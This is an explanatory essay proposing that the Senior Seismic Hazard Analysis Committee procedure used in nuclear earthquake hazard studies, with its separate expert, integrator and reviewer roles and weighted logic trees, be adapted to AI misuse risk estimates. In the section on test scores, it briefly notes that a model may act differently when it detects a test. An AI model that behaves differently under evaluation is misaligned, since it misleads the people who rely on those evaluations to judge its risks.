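# Separating Experts from Integrators: Nuclear Seismic Hazard Studies as a Model for AI Risk Estimates

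## AI risk estimates that need two kinds of expertise

An AI risk model is a structured estimate of how an AI system could contribute to serious harm, how likely that is, and how bad it would be. Regulators have begun to ask for such estimates. For example, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody has agreed what those methods are.

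Many of the numbers in these models are hard to estimate because they require expertise in both machine learning and the biology or computer security of the attack in question. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt for almost thirty years with a related problem, estimating how hard earthquakes might shake a nuclear plant. Its guidance is based on a procedure devised by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which separates the experts who supply or argue for evidence from the team that weighs it and is responsible for the result. No published AI risk study appears to have used this procedure, so the case for applying it to AI is an inference from the nuclear experience.

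### One estimate, two experts

Suppose a government wants to know the probability that a novice using a particular AI model will complete a defined stage of laboratory work within a fixed time. In a cyber version, the novice would have to complete a defined stage of an intrusion.

A machine learning expert knows how the AI model scored on tests of relevant knowledge, and how far to trust the scores. Some tests are now too easy to distinguish between strong models, developers can tune a model to a test, and a model may act differently when it detects one. The expert also knows how much performance improves with search tools or better instructions, how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests, and roughly how soon a better model will arrive. This knowledge isn't enough to determine how often a beginner gets through the stage, because a model can answer nearly every written question about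 a task and still be of little use to someone who struggles to carry it out.

A biosecurity expert knows where untrained people tend to fail, how long they take, which mistakes they can recover from and which they never notice. A cyber expert has similar knowledge of intrusions, and a sense of how well defended the target is and how fast its defenders react. But both may have little idea whether a particular AI model gives sound advice where a beginner gets stuck, or whether experience with last year's model helps predict how this one will perform.

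Asking both experts and averaging their answers does not fix this. The machine learning expert might see a test score of 90% and guess that 60% of novices would succeed, while the biologist might remember that nine in ten beginners fail and say 10%. The average, 35%, follows from neither person's evidence. Neither expert knows whether the advice addresses the problem that stopped the novice, or whether the novice can tell good advice from bad and act on it. The novices' success rate is a joint node, meaning a quantity that nobody can estimate well without both kinds of knowledge.

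*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modeling as scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, combined with risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. Each uncertain quantity in the resulting model is called a node. In a misuse scenario, the nodes typically include the number of attempts per year, the chance of getting through each stage, and the damage if an attempt succeeds. The analyst multiplies these to get the expected damage. With ten attempts a year, a 2% chance that any one of them gets through every stage, and $50 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $10 million a year. Because the estimate is a product, changing the probability of one stage changes the total by the same factor. If experts put a novice's chance of getting through one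 stage anywhere between 10% and 60%, that range alone makes the total vary sixfold.

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that is due to AI help. At a single node, it is the novice's chance of success with the AI model minus the chance without it. Across a whole scenario, it can also include more attackers, more attempts by each of them, or greater damage. The chance without AI is becoming harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to grow scarce as AI spreads into ordinary work, which may leave experiments with recruited participants as the only way to measure the difference.

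Nodes also depend on one another, though most current risk models treat them as independent. An AI model that is good at the tasks in one stage is probably good at those in the next. A machine learning expert would expect this link, but a biologist who estimates each stage separately could easily miss it. The number of possible links also grows quickly, since five nodes form ten pairs and ten nodes form forty-five.

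When data are too thin to estimate a number from, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities or ranges from people who know the subject. In AI, the data usually are too thin. Touzet and colleagues treat an AI model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, so a test score is only an input to a risk model. Incident records do not help much, since they rarely show what the AI contributed. But experts who have no data to calibrate on struggle to give informed answers. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both AI and the domain, who are rare.

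### How a seismic hazard analysis works

Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know how strongly the ground beneath it might shake. Baker (2015) explains in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that, in principle, they could record the shaking at the site for thousands of years and count how often it passed each level. Flood engineers often work in roughly this way, but earthquake records are far too short for the rare events that matter to a nuclear plant.

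Designing for the worst case fails because someone can always propose a larger earthquake, or stronger shaking from the same earthquake. Analysts instead estimate how often the shaking will exceed each level, using a calculation called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA).

The analysis begins with the earthquake sources. Some are known faults. Elsewhere, as in much of the eastern United States, geologists cannot identify individual faults, so they mark out areas within which an earthquake could start anywhere. For each source, the analysts estimate how often earthquakes occur and how large they are. In a typical region, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. In Baker's example, where magnitudes range from 5 to 8, fewer than 1% of earthquakes reach magnitude 7. The analysts also work out how far from the site each earthquake is likely to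 be.

Ground motion, the shaking that reaches the site, comes next. It increases with magnitude and decreases with distance, but only on average. During the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments 1 to 3 kilometers from the rupture recorded values from 0.15g to more than 1g on the same measure of shaking, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A ground motion model therefore has to give a range of possible values for each magnitude and distance.

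The last step puts these pieces together. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, give the basic equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

λ(a) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∬ P(A ≥ a | m, r) fᵢ(r | m) fᵢ(m) dr dm

Here νᵢ is the number of earthquakes a year on source i that are large enough to matter to engineers. The functions fᵢ(m) and fᵢ(r | m) describe how their magnitudes and distances are distributed, and P(A ≥ a | m, r) is the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r shakes the site at level a or more. The double integral gives the share of a source's earthquakes that reach level a. Multiplying by νᵢ turns that share into a yearly rate, and the sum adds the rates from all sources.

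In an invented example, a nearby fault produces 0.02 relevant earthquakes a year, and 1% of them shake the site above the chosen level, which gives 0.0002 a year. A more distant area produces 0.1 a year, and 0.1% of them shake the site above that level, which gives 0.0001. The total, 0.0003 a year or about once in 3,300 years, is the annual frequency of exceedance (λ) for that level of shaking. If earthquakes occur independently of one another, the chance of at least one exceedance in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), or about 1.2% over forty years. Repeating the calculation for many levels produces a hazard curve, in which the frequency is high for weak shaking and very low for strong shaking.

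The calculation includes both natural variability, called aleatory uncertainty, and lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. Budnitz and colleagues separate them with a thought experiment. If we had thousands of years of earthquake records and shaking measurements for a site, lack of knowledge would shrink almost to nothing, but nobody could say how strong next year's worst shaking would be. They admit that the distinction is somewhat arbitrary, since better models may explain part of what now looks like chance. A single hazard curve shows natural variability under one set of assumptions. Lack of knowledge appears as a family of curves, one for each set of assumptions that experts consider defensible.

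The same distinction applies to the novice in the laboratory. Even if everyone knew that exactly 20% of novices complete the stage with the AI model's help, the outcome of the next attempt would still be uncertain because of natural variability. Uncertainty about whether the true figure is 20% or 5% comes from missing knowledge, and Touzet and colleagues put most of the uncertainty about advanced AI in this second category. There is little history to go on, and outside researchers often cannot examine the systems. The developers themselves have no complete description of how an AI model works, because they fit it to data instead of designing it part by part.

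Earthquake specialists also had limited evidence and expertise divided across fields. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that even their causes are poorly understood, and competent scientists legitimately interpret the same limited data differently. A hazard study also needs geologists, seismologists and people trained in probability, and somebody has to combine what they know. The sponsors of the 1997 report thought that a good scientist is not necessarily a good integrator, and that a shortage of integrators partly explained why studies of the same region disagreed. The report's committee was set up after two large studies in the 1980s produced conflicting results. It concluded that the problem lay more in how people ran the studies than in the earth science.

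The analogy is imperfect because most factors in the seismic equation each need only one group of specialists. Those who study a fault can estimate how often it breaks without knowing how the waves will travel, then pass magnitudes and distances to colleagues who do. The novice's chance of completing a stage is harder to divide between specialists because it depends on how the AI model's advice interacts with the novice's difficulties. If anything, a joint node depends more on the integrator than an earthquake estimate does.

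### The SSHAC guidance

Three documents set out the procedure. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute jointly sponsored the seven-member committee, which began work in 1993 and published the first document in April 1997. The National Academies' review, *Summary and Conclusions*, identifies that document's central theme as the process of eliciting and aggregating expert opinion, though the document also covers the calculation. It defined four levels of study, from Level 1, the simplest, to Level 4, the most demanding.

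Fifteen years of use exposed gaps in the original SSHAC guidelines, which were general and focused mostly on Level 4. In April 2012 the NRC published a companion, *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (Kammerer and Ake, 2012), with practical advice for the two upper levels. The NRC's current guidance, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (October 2018), covers all four levels. It leaves the earlier documents and the studies based on them valid, but recommends that future studies follow the new guidelines.

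The 2018 guidelines are not legally binding, and a regulator may still not accept a study that follows them faithfully. The federal rules on reactor siting are binding, and Kammerer and Ake note that they require applicants to address the uncertainty in their earthquake estimates through a suitable analysis, such as a PSHA. Those rules may change. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, issued on July 1, 2026, proposes changes to the part of the federal code that contains them. Power Magazine describes the proposal as the most visible step yet toward carrying out a presidential order for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations and guidance.

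The 2018 guidelines call the method suitable for other natural hazards, such as tsunamis and volcanic eruptions, but don't give detailed instructions for them because too few people had tried it. Applying the method to AI misuse would extend it further, because the hazard there includes a human adversary.

The procedure centers on a division of roles. A resource expert impartially presents data, a model or a method, including its limits, without interpreting what it means for the hazard. A proponent expert argues for a particular model or value and defends it under questioning. The technical integration (TI) team questions both, evaluates all the evidence, builds a model that weights competing interpretations, and takes ownership of the result. NRC contrasts this with classical expert elicitation, which assumes that experts can already answer the question and that a facilitator only has to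 draw the answers out. That assumption is usually false for a joint node, because the machine learning expert and the biologist each have only part of the answer. Somebody has to learn enough from both to form a complete one.

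## What each participant in a SSHAC study may and may not do

When a geologist tells a hazard study that a fault could produce a magnitude 7 earthquake, she may be defending a theory she has published, giving the view she settled on after weighing rival theories, or reporting what most of her colleagues would accept. An analyst who doesn't know which she is doing can't tell how much weight her answer deserves. In *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) report that earlier studies often left this unclear, and that experts in many of them took on several of these roles at once. In *Recommendations for PSHA*, the 1997 report that the paper summarizes, SSHAC called such confusion a common source of difficulty.

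Clearly defined roles now come first among the five features that NRC expects of every SSHAC study. The main ones are these:

| Role | Task | Limits | Owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents data, or a model or method, impartially | May not advocate, or interpret the material in terms of hazard | Only the material presented |
| Proponent expert | Argues for a model, method or value and defends it | Takes no part in weighting | Only the material presented |
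| Technical integration (TI) team | Evaluates all the evidence, then builds and weights the model | May not advocate, or exclude a view without documenting why | The model, as a team and as individuals |
| Technical facilitator integrator (TFI), Level 4 only | Guides separate evaluators and combines their models | Does not act as an evaluator | The combined model |
| Participatory peer review panel (PPRP) | Reviews the process and the justifications from start to finish | May not join in the technical assessments | No part of the model |

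The model's intellectual owners must explain it and defend it as a fair account of what the evidence supports. The sponsor pays for the study and is the commercial owner of everything the study produces.

### Resource experts and the line between data and interpretation

A resource expert has usually worked for years on one region's geology or earthquake record, or on a particular dataset or method. The expert explains the data's origin, precision and limitations to the TI team and answers questions candidly. The presentation must not extend to the hazard inputs. In a hypothetical case, the compiler of an earthquake catalog could explain that it misses most small earthquakes before 1930, but should not recommend a rate for large ones. The same rule applies to contractors who present new data they collected for the study. The rule helps keep the team from absorbing one interpretation before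 it has heard the others.

NRC concedes that most problems in earth science have no clear boundary between data and interpretation. To map underground structures, for instance, geophysicists send waves into the earth and record the reflections. "Data" can mean the raw record, or the same record after someone has marked which reflections are faults, folds or beds of rock. Resource experts also tend to move from discussing their measurements to discussing the models they have built from them. The team's lead therefore tries to limit the first workshop to data and leave the debate over interpretations to the second, accepting that some interpretations will come up early. This works only if the lead knows the subject well enough to notice when a speaker moves from data to interpretation.

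Tests of AI models would raise the same difficulty. A model's answers are data in the narrow sense, but its score also reflects someone's decisions about which answers count as correct, how many attempts to allow and whether a refusal is a failure. A resource expert could present the score if they disclosed those decisions. The TI team would then decide whether a high score means that a novice would do better in the laboratory with the model's help.

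### Proponent experts

A proponent expert may defend their own model or another researcher's, and the model need not be published. The team may invite a proponent because the model is controversial. The proponent must disclose the model's weaknesses as well as its strengths, unlike a lawyer arguing a case in court. A proponent needs as much knowledge as a resource expert, and must also be able to defend a position under questioning and be willing to admit its assumptions.

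NRC expects the lead to support proponents where necessary, so that the team doesn't judge a model by how well somebody presented it, and to make sure the team hears the views of people who can't attend. NRC also suggests asking proponents how much support their position has among other specialists, which gives the team some protection against a persuasive speaker with few followers.

After the questioning, the TI team records the competing models in a logic tree, a branching set of weighted alternatives, and proponents have no say in the weights. If they did, each would be judging their own model against a rival's, and the result would depend partly on which experts had accepted the invitation. Proponents have also heard less of the evidence, since an outside expert generally attends one workshop or perhaps two, while members of the TI team must attend them all.

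### The TI team

Members of the TI team are first evaluators and then integrators. As evaluators, they judge how reliable each dataset, model and method is in general and whether it applies to the site. They also test models against observations where they can. As integrators, they build the study's own model, choose its branches and weights, and explain those choices.

Earthquake science is a small field, so people who are qualified for this work may have published models that the study has to consider. NRC lets them take part but expects them to give up the role of proponent and examine their own models as critically as anyone else's. This is harder later in the study, when the team usually has to develop new models because existing ones rarely supply everything that a hazard calculation needs. Team members must not become proponents of the new models either.

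The team may leave a proponent's view out of the logic tree, but it has to document its reasons for excluding any model that exists in the technical community. It may not include a view it considers indefensible at a very low weight just to be diplomatic. NRC objects that this corrupts the evaluation, adds needless computation and can have unforeseen effects on the result. As an invented example, suppose every defensible model puts the annual frequency of some level of shaking at 1 in 100,000, while a model the team doesn't believe puts it at 1 in 100. If the team gives the second model a weight of 1%, the average rises to about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the figure the team can defend.

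A team that only chose among published models could also produce too narrow a distribution, even if it judged each model fairly. The published models may not cover the full range of possibilities, and experts tend to underestimate how much they don't know.

A member needs a strong technical background, a record of published or reviewed work, some familiarity with quantifying uncertainty, and the ability to see the strengths and weaknesses of other people's models. The selection criteria also include flexibility and the ability to simplify. NRC would not turn away an otherwise suitable expert who doesn't understand how a hazard calculation works, because the project's leaders can teach that. Members serve as individuals and do not represent their employers, and no single organization should dominate the team. This approach would suit joint nodes, because a team's members can cover both fields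 between them if they are willing to learn from one another.

The TI lead runs the meetings, chooses the outside experts with the team, and warns members when a bias may be influencing them. Colleagues have to regard the lead as a peer. If a member turns out to be underqualified, doesn't engage with the work, or repeatedly fails to be impartial, the lead must raise the problem and, if it continues, arrange to have that member removed. NRC recommends telling members the selection criteria at the start, partly because this gives the lead clear grounds for removing someone.

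The lead must also make sure that the team owns the model, collectively and individually. Subgroups often draft different parts of it, but every member has to understand and endorse what the others decided. This would be demanding for a joint node, because the biologist would have to be ready to defend how the team used the AI model's test scores, and the machine learning expert would have to be ready to defend the team's estimate of how often beginners fail without help.

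### The facilitator in a Level 4 study

In a Level 4 study, several experts, or small groups of experts, each evaluate the evidence and produce their own complete logic tree, rather than building one model together as a single team. The TFI meets each of them separately, probes their reasoning, makes sure they all have the same information, and combines the results. The TFI needs the same technical standing as a TI lead and a particularly good understanding of the biases that affect expert judgment.

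The TFI usually combines the logic trees by giving each the same weight, but still has to justify doing so. Budnitz and colleagues argue that equal weights make sense only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and either fully independent or about equally dependent. People who trained in the same field and read the same papers are unlikely to be independent. The TFI therefore aims for roughly equal dependence, using long, structured discussions to make sure that all the experts know the same data, models and arguments before combining their judgments.

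One expert may hold a view that the others find baseless. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Mercalli scale of shaking and damage, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would have given this view a fifth of the total weight. The 1998 paper proposes treating the panel as a sample of the wider scientific community. If the panelists, including the outlier, agree that only one specialist in a hundred would take this position, the TFI can give it a weight of one in a hundred. The current guidelines reserve weight for defensible interpretations, which suggests that a view with neither data nor reasoning behind it should get none.

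The TFI can also reduce an expert's weight or remove the expert, under carefully controlled conditions. But SSHAC insisted in its 1997 report that a TFI is not a "super-expert" with the final say on which scientific models are best. The evaluators remain responsible for their own interpretations, while the TFI is responsible for the combined result and must defend the process that produced it.

### The review panel

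The participatory peer review panel (PPRP) checks whether the study has followed the procedure, and whether the team has considered the full range of evidence and justified its technical decisions. Together, its members must know every technical aspect of the hazard analysis. In the NRC's experience, a panel of five works well.

Reviewers should point out any data, models or proponents that the team has overlooked. They should also decide whether the team has justified its choices, regardless of their own views, but they should not review the weights in detail. A reviewer who would have given a model a weight of 50% has no grounds to object to 20% if the team has explained that figure well, but should object to a weight of 50% that the team has not explained. If reviewers pressed for their own weights, they would become integrators, and nobody independent would be left to check the result.

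Several other rules protect this separation. Reviewers serve as individuals and may not speak for their employers. They observe the first two workshops and may raise concerns only at the end of the day or in private meetings with the project's leaders. At the third workshop, when there is a preliminary model to examine, they question the team directly. The panel's chair keeps out of the formal record any comments that stem from a reviewer's personal scientific curiosity.

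The study counts as a success only if the panel confirms in a closing letter that the study followed the procedure and that the team adequately defended its technical assessments. NRC acknowledges that reviewers will very likely know the people whose work they are reviewing, and may be collaborating with them elsewhere. It considers it unrealistic to expect much distance in such a small field, so it relies on disclosure and the reviewers' own vigilance.

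### Sponsors, coordinators and analysts

The sponsor specifies what the study must deliver and appoints a project manager. The project manager runs the budget and schedule and passes messages between the sponsor, the panel and the technical staff. Once work begins, the sponsor may announce changes to the schedule or deliverables and answer questions, but may not otherwise intervene. The sponsor's representatives and regulators attend the workshops as observers.

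The project technical integrator coordinates the technical work, especially the interface quantities that one group of experts estimates and another uses as input. For example, one TI team describes the earthquake sources and another describes the ground motion, and both must use the same magnitude scale. In several studies, a TI lead has also done this job, which makes coordination easier but gives that person a heavy workload.

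The hazard analyst runs the calculations. The TI team gives the analyst a document that lists every branch and weight but omits the arguments for them, which the calculation doesn't use. NRC wants this document to be clear enough that the analyst never has to interpret it, because an analyst who guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous entry would be making a technical judgment that belongs to the team.

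### Switching roles

The roles are fixed, but people can move between some of them. A resource expert or TI team member may act as a proponent at a designated point in the study, provided everyone present knows about the switch. A team member must be ready to return to impartial evaluation afterward. In a Level 4 study, the TFI may also ask an evaluator to act temporarily as a proponent, solely to explain a particular model. Reviewers may not switch roles, because they must remain independent throughout the study.

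One person may play several roles, but only one at a time, and the listeners know which one they are hearing. This distinguishes the arrangement from the confusion that the committee complained about. For example, a researcher who had designed a test of AI models could sit on a TI team, spend an hour arguing that the scores predict what novices can do, and then help to evaluate that argument.

It is harder to establish whether people can change their attitude on request. NRC reports that the arrangement has been useful in practice, because those who switched roles were willing to reveal specific weaknesses in their own models and sometimes proposed that the study not adopt those models. That is encouraging, but NRC names no cases, gives no numbers, and does not report how often members went back to the team still favoring their own models.

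### Why SSHAC separates advocacy from evaluation

Separating the roles is partly a defense against common errors of judgment. People favor models they know well, especially ones they developed, and they often fail to mention assumptions that seem obvious to them. A proponent who has to answer questions from skeptical colleagues is more likely to state those assumptions. NRC states that the most effective remedy for such biases is to make experts aware of them, although it describes its own treatment of the subject as deliberately simplified. Even if that claim is too optimistic, separating the roles is still useful because other people test each expert's reasoning.

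Separating the roles also lets a study benefit from advocates without giving them control. The person who developed a model usually knows the most about it, so a study that excluded them would lose useful knowledge. But if they also set the model's weight, that weight would partly reflect how strongly they believe in the model, as well as how good it is.

The committee was more confident in this reasoning than the historical evidence justifies. It blamed procedure for the conflict between the two large studies of the 1980s, but admitted in its 1997 report that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation. Reviewers from the National Academies had asked the committee to document how it drew its lessons from past work. They found that the final report didn't give these details and cited no earlier hazard analyses apart from those two studies. Confused roles may well have contributed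 to the disagreement, but the committee did not show that they caused it.

### The contrast with classical elicitation

In a classical elicitation, analysts ask experts focused questions, the experts answer individually, and a separate process combines their answers. One of the two 1980s studies roughly followed this method. Staff at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory questioned many experts individually and then combined their interpretations. According to Budnitz and colleagues, sponsors of some earlier studies chose an inflexible formula for combining the answers before the work began, and some experts complained that it was a "black box" to them.

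Experts in a SSHAC study are supposed to learn from the resource experts, the proponents and one another, then revise their judgments when calculations show which of their assumptions matter most. Budnitz and colleagues recommend active listening, a technique borrowed from education. The group treats an argument as fully understood only when every listener can explain it back to the person who made it, whether or not they agree. This would be a useful test for a joint node. A biologist who can explain why a high test score might exaggerate an AI model's practical value has learned part of what the estimate requires.

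A classical elicitation usually reports the combined judgment of the experts who took part, whereas the 1998 paper treats the panel as a sample and aims to represent what the whole informed scientific community knows. It distinguishes four kinds of consensus. Experts might all accept the same answer, or the same probability distribution for it. They might also agree that a combined distribution represents their panel, or that it represents the wider community. The committee sought the last kind and thought it potentially the easiest to reach, because scientists who disagree about an answer can still agree on how divided their field is.

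The National Academies reviewers welcomed the distinction between proponents and evaluators, but were not sure that experts can assess the views of a whole community on every relevant issue. Under the NRC's current guidelines, a team instead aims to capture the range of technically defensible interpretations. It can do this by examining arguments, without guessing how opinion is distributed across the community, but it has more discretion because it decides what counts as defensible.

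The SSHAC process overlaps with expert elicitation. NRC describes it as a structured way of eliciting expert judgment, and NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) covers elicitation more generally. Where a specialist can estimate a quantity from their own knowledge, a few well-designed questions may be enough, and much cheaper.

### Authority in a few hands

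This arrangement gives a small group a great deal of power to decide which views are defensible and how much weight each one gets. In a Level 3 study, each TI team typically has somewhat more than five members, and in the simplest studies it may have only two. The committee's warning against super-experts offers limited protection, because it concerned a TFI who combines other people's evaluations, whereas a Level 3 TI team sets the weights on the models itself.

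The appointment process adds to the concern, because every appointment can be traced back to the sponsor, which pays for the study and has an interest in its result. According to NRC, the sponsor chooses the project manager, who chooses the project technical integrator and the chair of the review panel. The manager and the integrator pick the TI leads, who pick their teams with the agreement of the manager and the integrator. The manager and the chair select the other reviewers.

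Several checks limit this power. The PPRP reviews the composition of the teams and can suggest further outside experts. The documentation must be detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the analysis, and the regulator makes its own decision at the end. A sponsor can also choose a Level 4 study, in which several evaluators build separate models and disagreement between them stays visible for longer. However, NRC places equal confidence in Levels 3 and 4, and most sponsors of nuclear studies have preferred Level 3, which is less burdensome.

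None of these checks can prove that the weights are right. NRC states that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the range of defensible interpretations, and that confirmation has to come from following the procedure faithfully and from the panel's endorsement. A team could reason carefully, document everything, satisfy its reviewers and still be wrong. For a joint node, the risk of error would be greatest if only one team member understood how AI models behave. The others could challenge that member only as far as they had learned the subject, and a review panel without a machine learning expert would be unlikely to notice a mistake.

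## How a SSHAC study turns evidence into a weighted model

A TI team has wide discretion, but it must work in a set order and explain its decisions in writing. The order is easiest to follow in a Level 3 study, where a workshop marks each main stage.

### From project plan to closure letter

The project manager and the project technical integrator start by writing a project plan, which the sponsor approves and the review panel examines. The plan names the participants, sets the schedule, and specifies which results the engineers will receive. Designers of nuclear plants generally need to know the strength of shaking at annual frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A complete risk analysis of the plant may need frequencies as low as 1 in 100 million, which may require the team to consider different models. The NRC does not let analysts simply extend a finished hazard curve to lower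 frequencies, so the sponsor has to choose the lowest frequency before the calculations begin.

The TI team then lists the information it wants, and a database manager collects it and gives every member access. The material ranges from journal papers to exploration companies' records and unpublished project reports. The team itself judges the quality of the data, and NRC warns against rejecting a dataset merely because nobody can show that its collectors followed a formal quality program. In one regional study of the central and eastern United States, the team kept tables showing all the data it had considered and how much it relied on each item. Later readers can tell from such tables whether the team rejected a dataset or never saw it.

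The sponsor may also pay for new measurements, such as boreholes or field studies of past fault movements. These are optional, but the NRC accepts expert judgment as a substitute for data only where the budget and schedule rule out measurement. New data do not always reduce the uncertainty, and sometimes they show that the earlier estimate was too confident.

Workshop 1 begins with participants discussing which issues matter most to the hazard. The TI lead may run trial calculations beforehand to find the inputs with the largest effect. Resource experts describe the relevant data only after this discussion. In NRC's experience, specialists are eager to talk about data but often need steering toward the data that matter. The trial results appear only in relative form, for example with every level of shaking divided by that of a reference case. If team members saw actual hazard values this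 early, they might anchor on them, adjusting too little when later evidence pointed elsewhere.

In Workshop 2, the TI lead tries to schedule competing models of the same subject side by side, and steers the debate toward what each model implies for the hazard calculation. Two very different theories of why a fault moves might predict the same number of large earthquakes, in which case the team would not need to choose between them.

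Workshops usually last three to five days and bring together 25 to 50 people. Afterward the review panel sends written comments, and the TI leads reply in writing. This early review saves work, because if the panel found only at the end that the team had missed an important model, the team might have to repeat almost everything.

The team builds its model between the workshops, in closed working meetings that also last three to five days. NRC suggests at least four per study. One or two reviewers may watch but not take part. Team members compare the competing models with the data, decide which are defensible, and agree on preliminary branches and weights. NRC advises them not to write up this preliminary model in detail, because people become reluctant to change a judgment they have put a lot of effort into documenting.

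The hazard analyst calculates the hazard from the preliminary model and plots the results. The plots show which earthquake sources dominate the hazard, how the result would change if the team relied on a single branch, and which inputs cause most of the uncertainty.

At Workshop 3, the team presents the preliminary model and these results, and the reviewers question the team directly. The results help the team decide where to focus its remaining effort, but the team is not supposed to use them to justify cutting off part of the distribution.

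NRC gives two pieces of advice about showing the team actual hazard values that are hard to reconcile. It recommends showing the values at Workshop 3, because they help the team finish the model. But if the sponsor has already chosen a reactor design approved for a certain level of shaking, team members may be tempted to keep their hazard estimate below that level. NRC considers it very important that they not know the numerical results midway through such a study. An AI developer that had already published a risk threshold for releasing a model would put its assessors in a similar position.

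The team revises the model in at least one more working meeting. Large changes may require another round of calculations and feedback. Once the leads give the hazard analyst the final list of branches and weights, no one can change the model. The leads then brief the review panel, sometimes for several days, before anyone writes the report. The reviewers can ask about each weight while the reasoning is fresh and point out which decisions the report needs to explain most fully.

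The final report has to cover the evidence the team considered, the models it rejected, and the justification for every branch and weight. It gives the mean hazard curve and curves for several percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. The reviewers comment on a draft, and the team answers each comment in writing. One round of comments is usually enough. The panel then issues its closure letter, and the regulator can accept the study, accept it with exceptions, or reject it. SSHAC hoped the numbers from such a study would stay stable for five to ten years, or until significant new information appeared.

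### Center, body and range

Experts interpret the same limited earthquake record differently, so the team has to produce a distribution. The guidelines describe it by its center (the best estimate), its body (the shape of the distribution around that estimate) and its range (the upper and lower limits).

The guidelines have changed what this distribution is supposed to represent. In 1997 it was the views of the "informed technical community", a phrase that still headed a section of Kammerer and Ake's 2012 guidelines. In the 2018 guidelines it is the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". The wider community still determines what the team has to evaluate, but not what it has to include.

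The difference would matter if nine in ten specialists used one model, mainly because it was published first, while new recordings fitted a rival model better. A team that took the older target literally might give the rival a weight of about 0.1 to match the division of opinion. Under the current target, the team would examine the recordings and could give the rival most of the weight. The current target also seems better suited to joint nodes, because so few people know both machine learning and biosecurity that there is hardly an informed community whose views a team could represent.

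### The arithmetic of a logic tree

A logic tree has a branching point for each uncertain part of the model. The branches at each point are alternative models or values, and their weights add up to 1. Each weight is the team's relative confidence in a branch, and the hazard analyst treats it as a probability when calculating the mean hazard.

Suppose a team has two defensible models of the earthquake sources near a site. It gives a weight of 0.6 to a "quiet" model, in which relevant earthquakes are rarer, and 0.4 to an "active" model. It also has two ground motion models, a "weak" one weighted 0.7 and a "strong" one weighted 0.3. Each path through the tree gives a different estimate of how often shaking will exceed a chosen level. A path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

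| Source model | Ground motion model | Weight of path | Exceedances per 10,000 years | Weight × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet (0.6) | Weak (0.7) | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Quiet (0.6) | Strong (0.3) | 0.18 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Active (0.4) | Weak (0.7) | 0.28 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Active (0.4) | Strong (0.3) | 0.12 | 6 | 0.72 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 2.24 |

The weighted mean is 2.24 exceedances per 10,000 years, or about one in 4,500 years. The estimates range from 1 to 6, and the median is 2. The mean is higher than the median because the last path has 12% of the weight but contributes almost a third of the total. In a real study, the analyst repeats this calculation for many levels of shaking, so each path gives a complete hazard curve.

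The team can use the same numbers to see where more research would help. The mean would fall to 1.4 if the team knew that the weak ground motion model was right, and rise to 4.2 if it knew that the strong one was. Settling the choice of source model would change the mean to either 1.6 or 3.2. Disagreement over ground motion accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in this example, so the team has reason to look first for recordings that could distinguish the weak model from the strong one.

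The tree also shows how the token weights that NRC forbids would distort the distribution. Suppose the team adds an indefensible third ground motion model, which gives frequencies a hundred times those of the weak model. The team gives it a weight of 0.01 and reduces the other two weights slightly. The median stays at 2, but the mean rises from 2.24 to about 3.6. The top of the range rises from 6 to 200, so the team appears far more uncertain than it is.

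A tree can also have the opposite fault, with many branches that add little to the range of results. If a team replaced the weak model with five published models that all predicted nearly the same shaking, the tree would look more thorough but the distribution would barely change. NRC cautions that adding more published ground motion models does not necessarily broaden the result, and that it is often hard to see how the weights affect the resulting distribution. Several projects have therefore chosen one "backbone" model and filled the branches with scaled and adjusted versions of it. The spacing of the branches then shows directly how uncertain the team is about the shaking.

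### How two teams can share one calculation

In the example, the source team and the ground motion team could work separately because their contributions multiply. The active source model doubles the frequency whichever ground motion model applies, and the strong ground motion model triples it whichever source model applies. Each team can therefore average its own factor, and the analyst can multiply the two averages:

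(0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3) = 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24

Neither team needs to know the other's weights.

Real ground motion models rarely differ by a single factor, since two models might agree on small earthquakes and disagree on large ones. The teams can still work separately because the hazard equation takes a separate input from each. For each combination of magnitude and distance, the analyst multiplies the source team's rate of such earthquakes by the ground motion team's probability that one of them exceeds the chosen level of shaking, then adds up the products to get the hazard. If the two teams' weights are independent, the analyst can calculate the mean hazard from the average rates and average probabilities. The percentiles are harder to calculate because they depend on how the branches combine.

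This works only if both teams define the interface quantities the same way. Most modern ground motion models use a scale called moment magnitude, so the source team has to use it too. Since earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, a mismatch of 0.3 units between the teams' scales would make the rate at a given magnitude wrong by a factor of about two.

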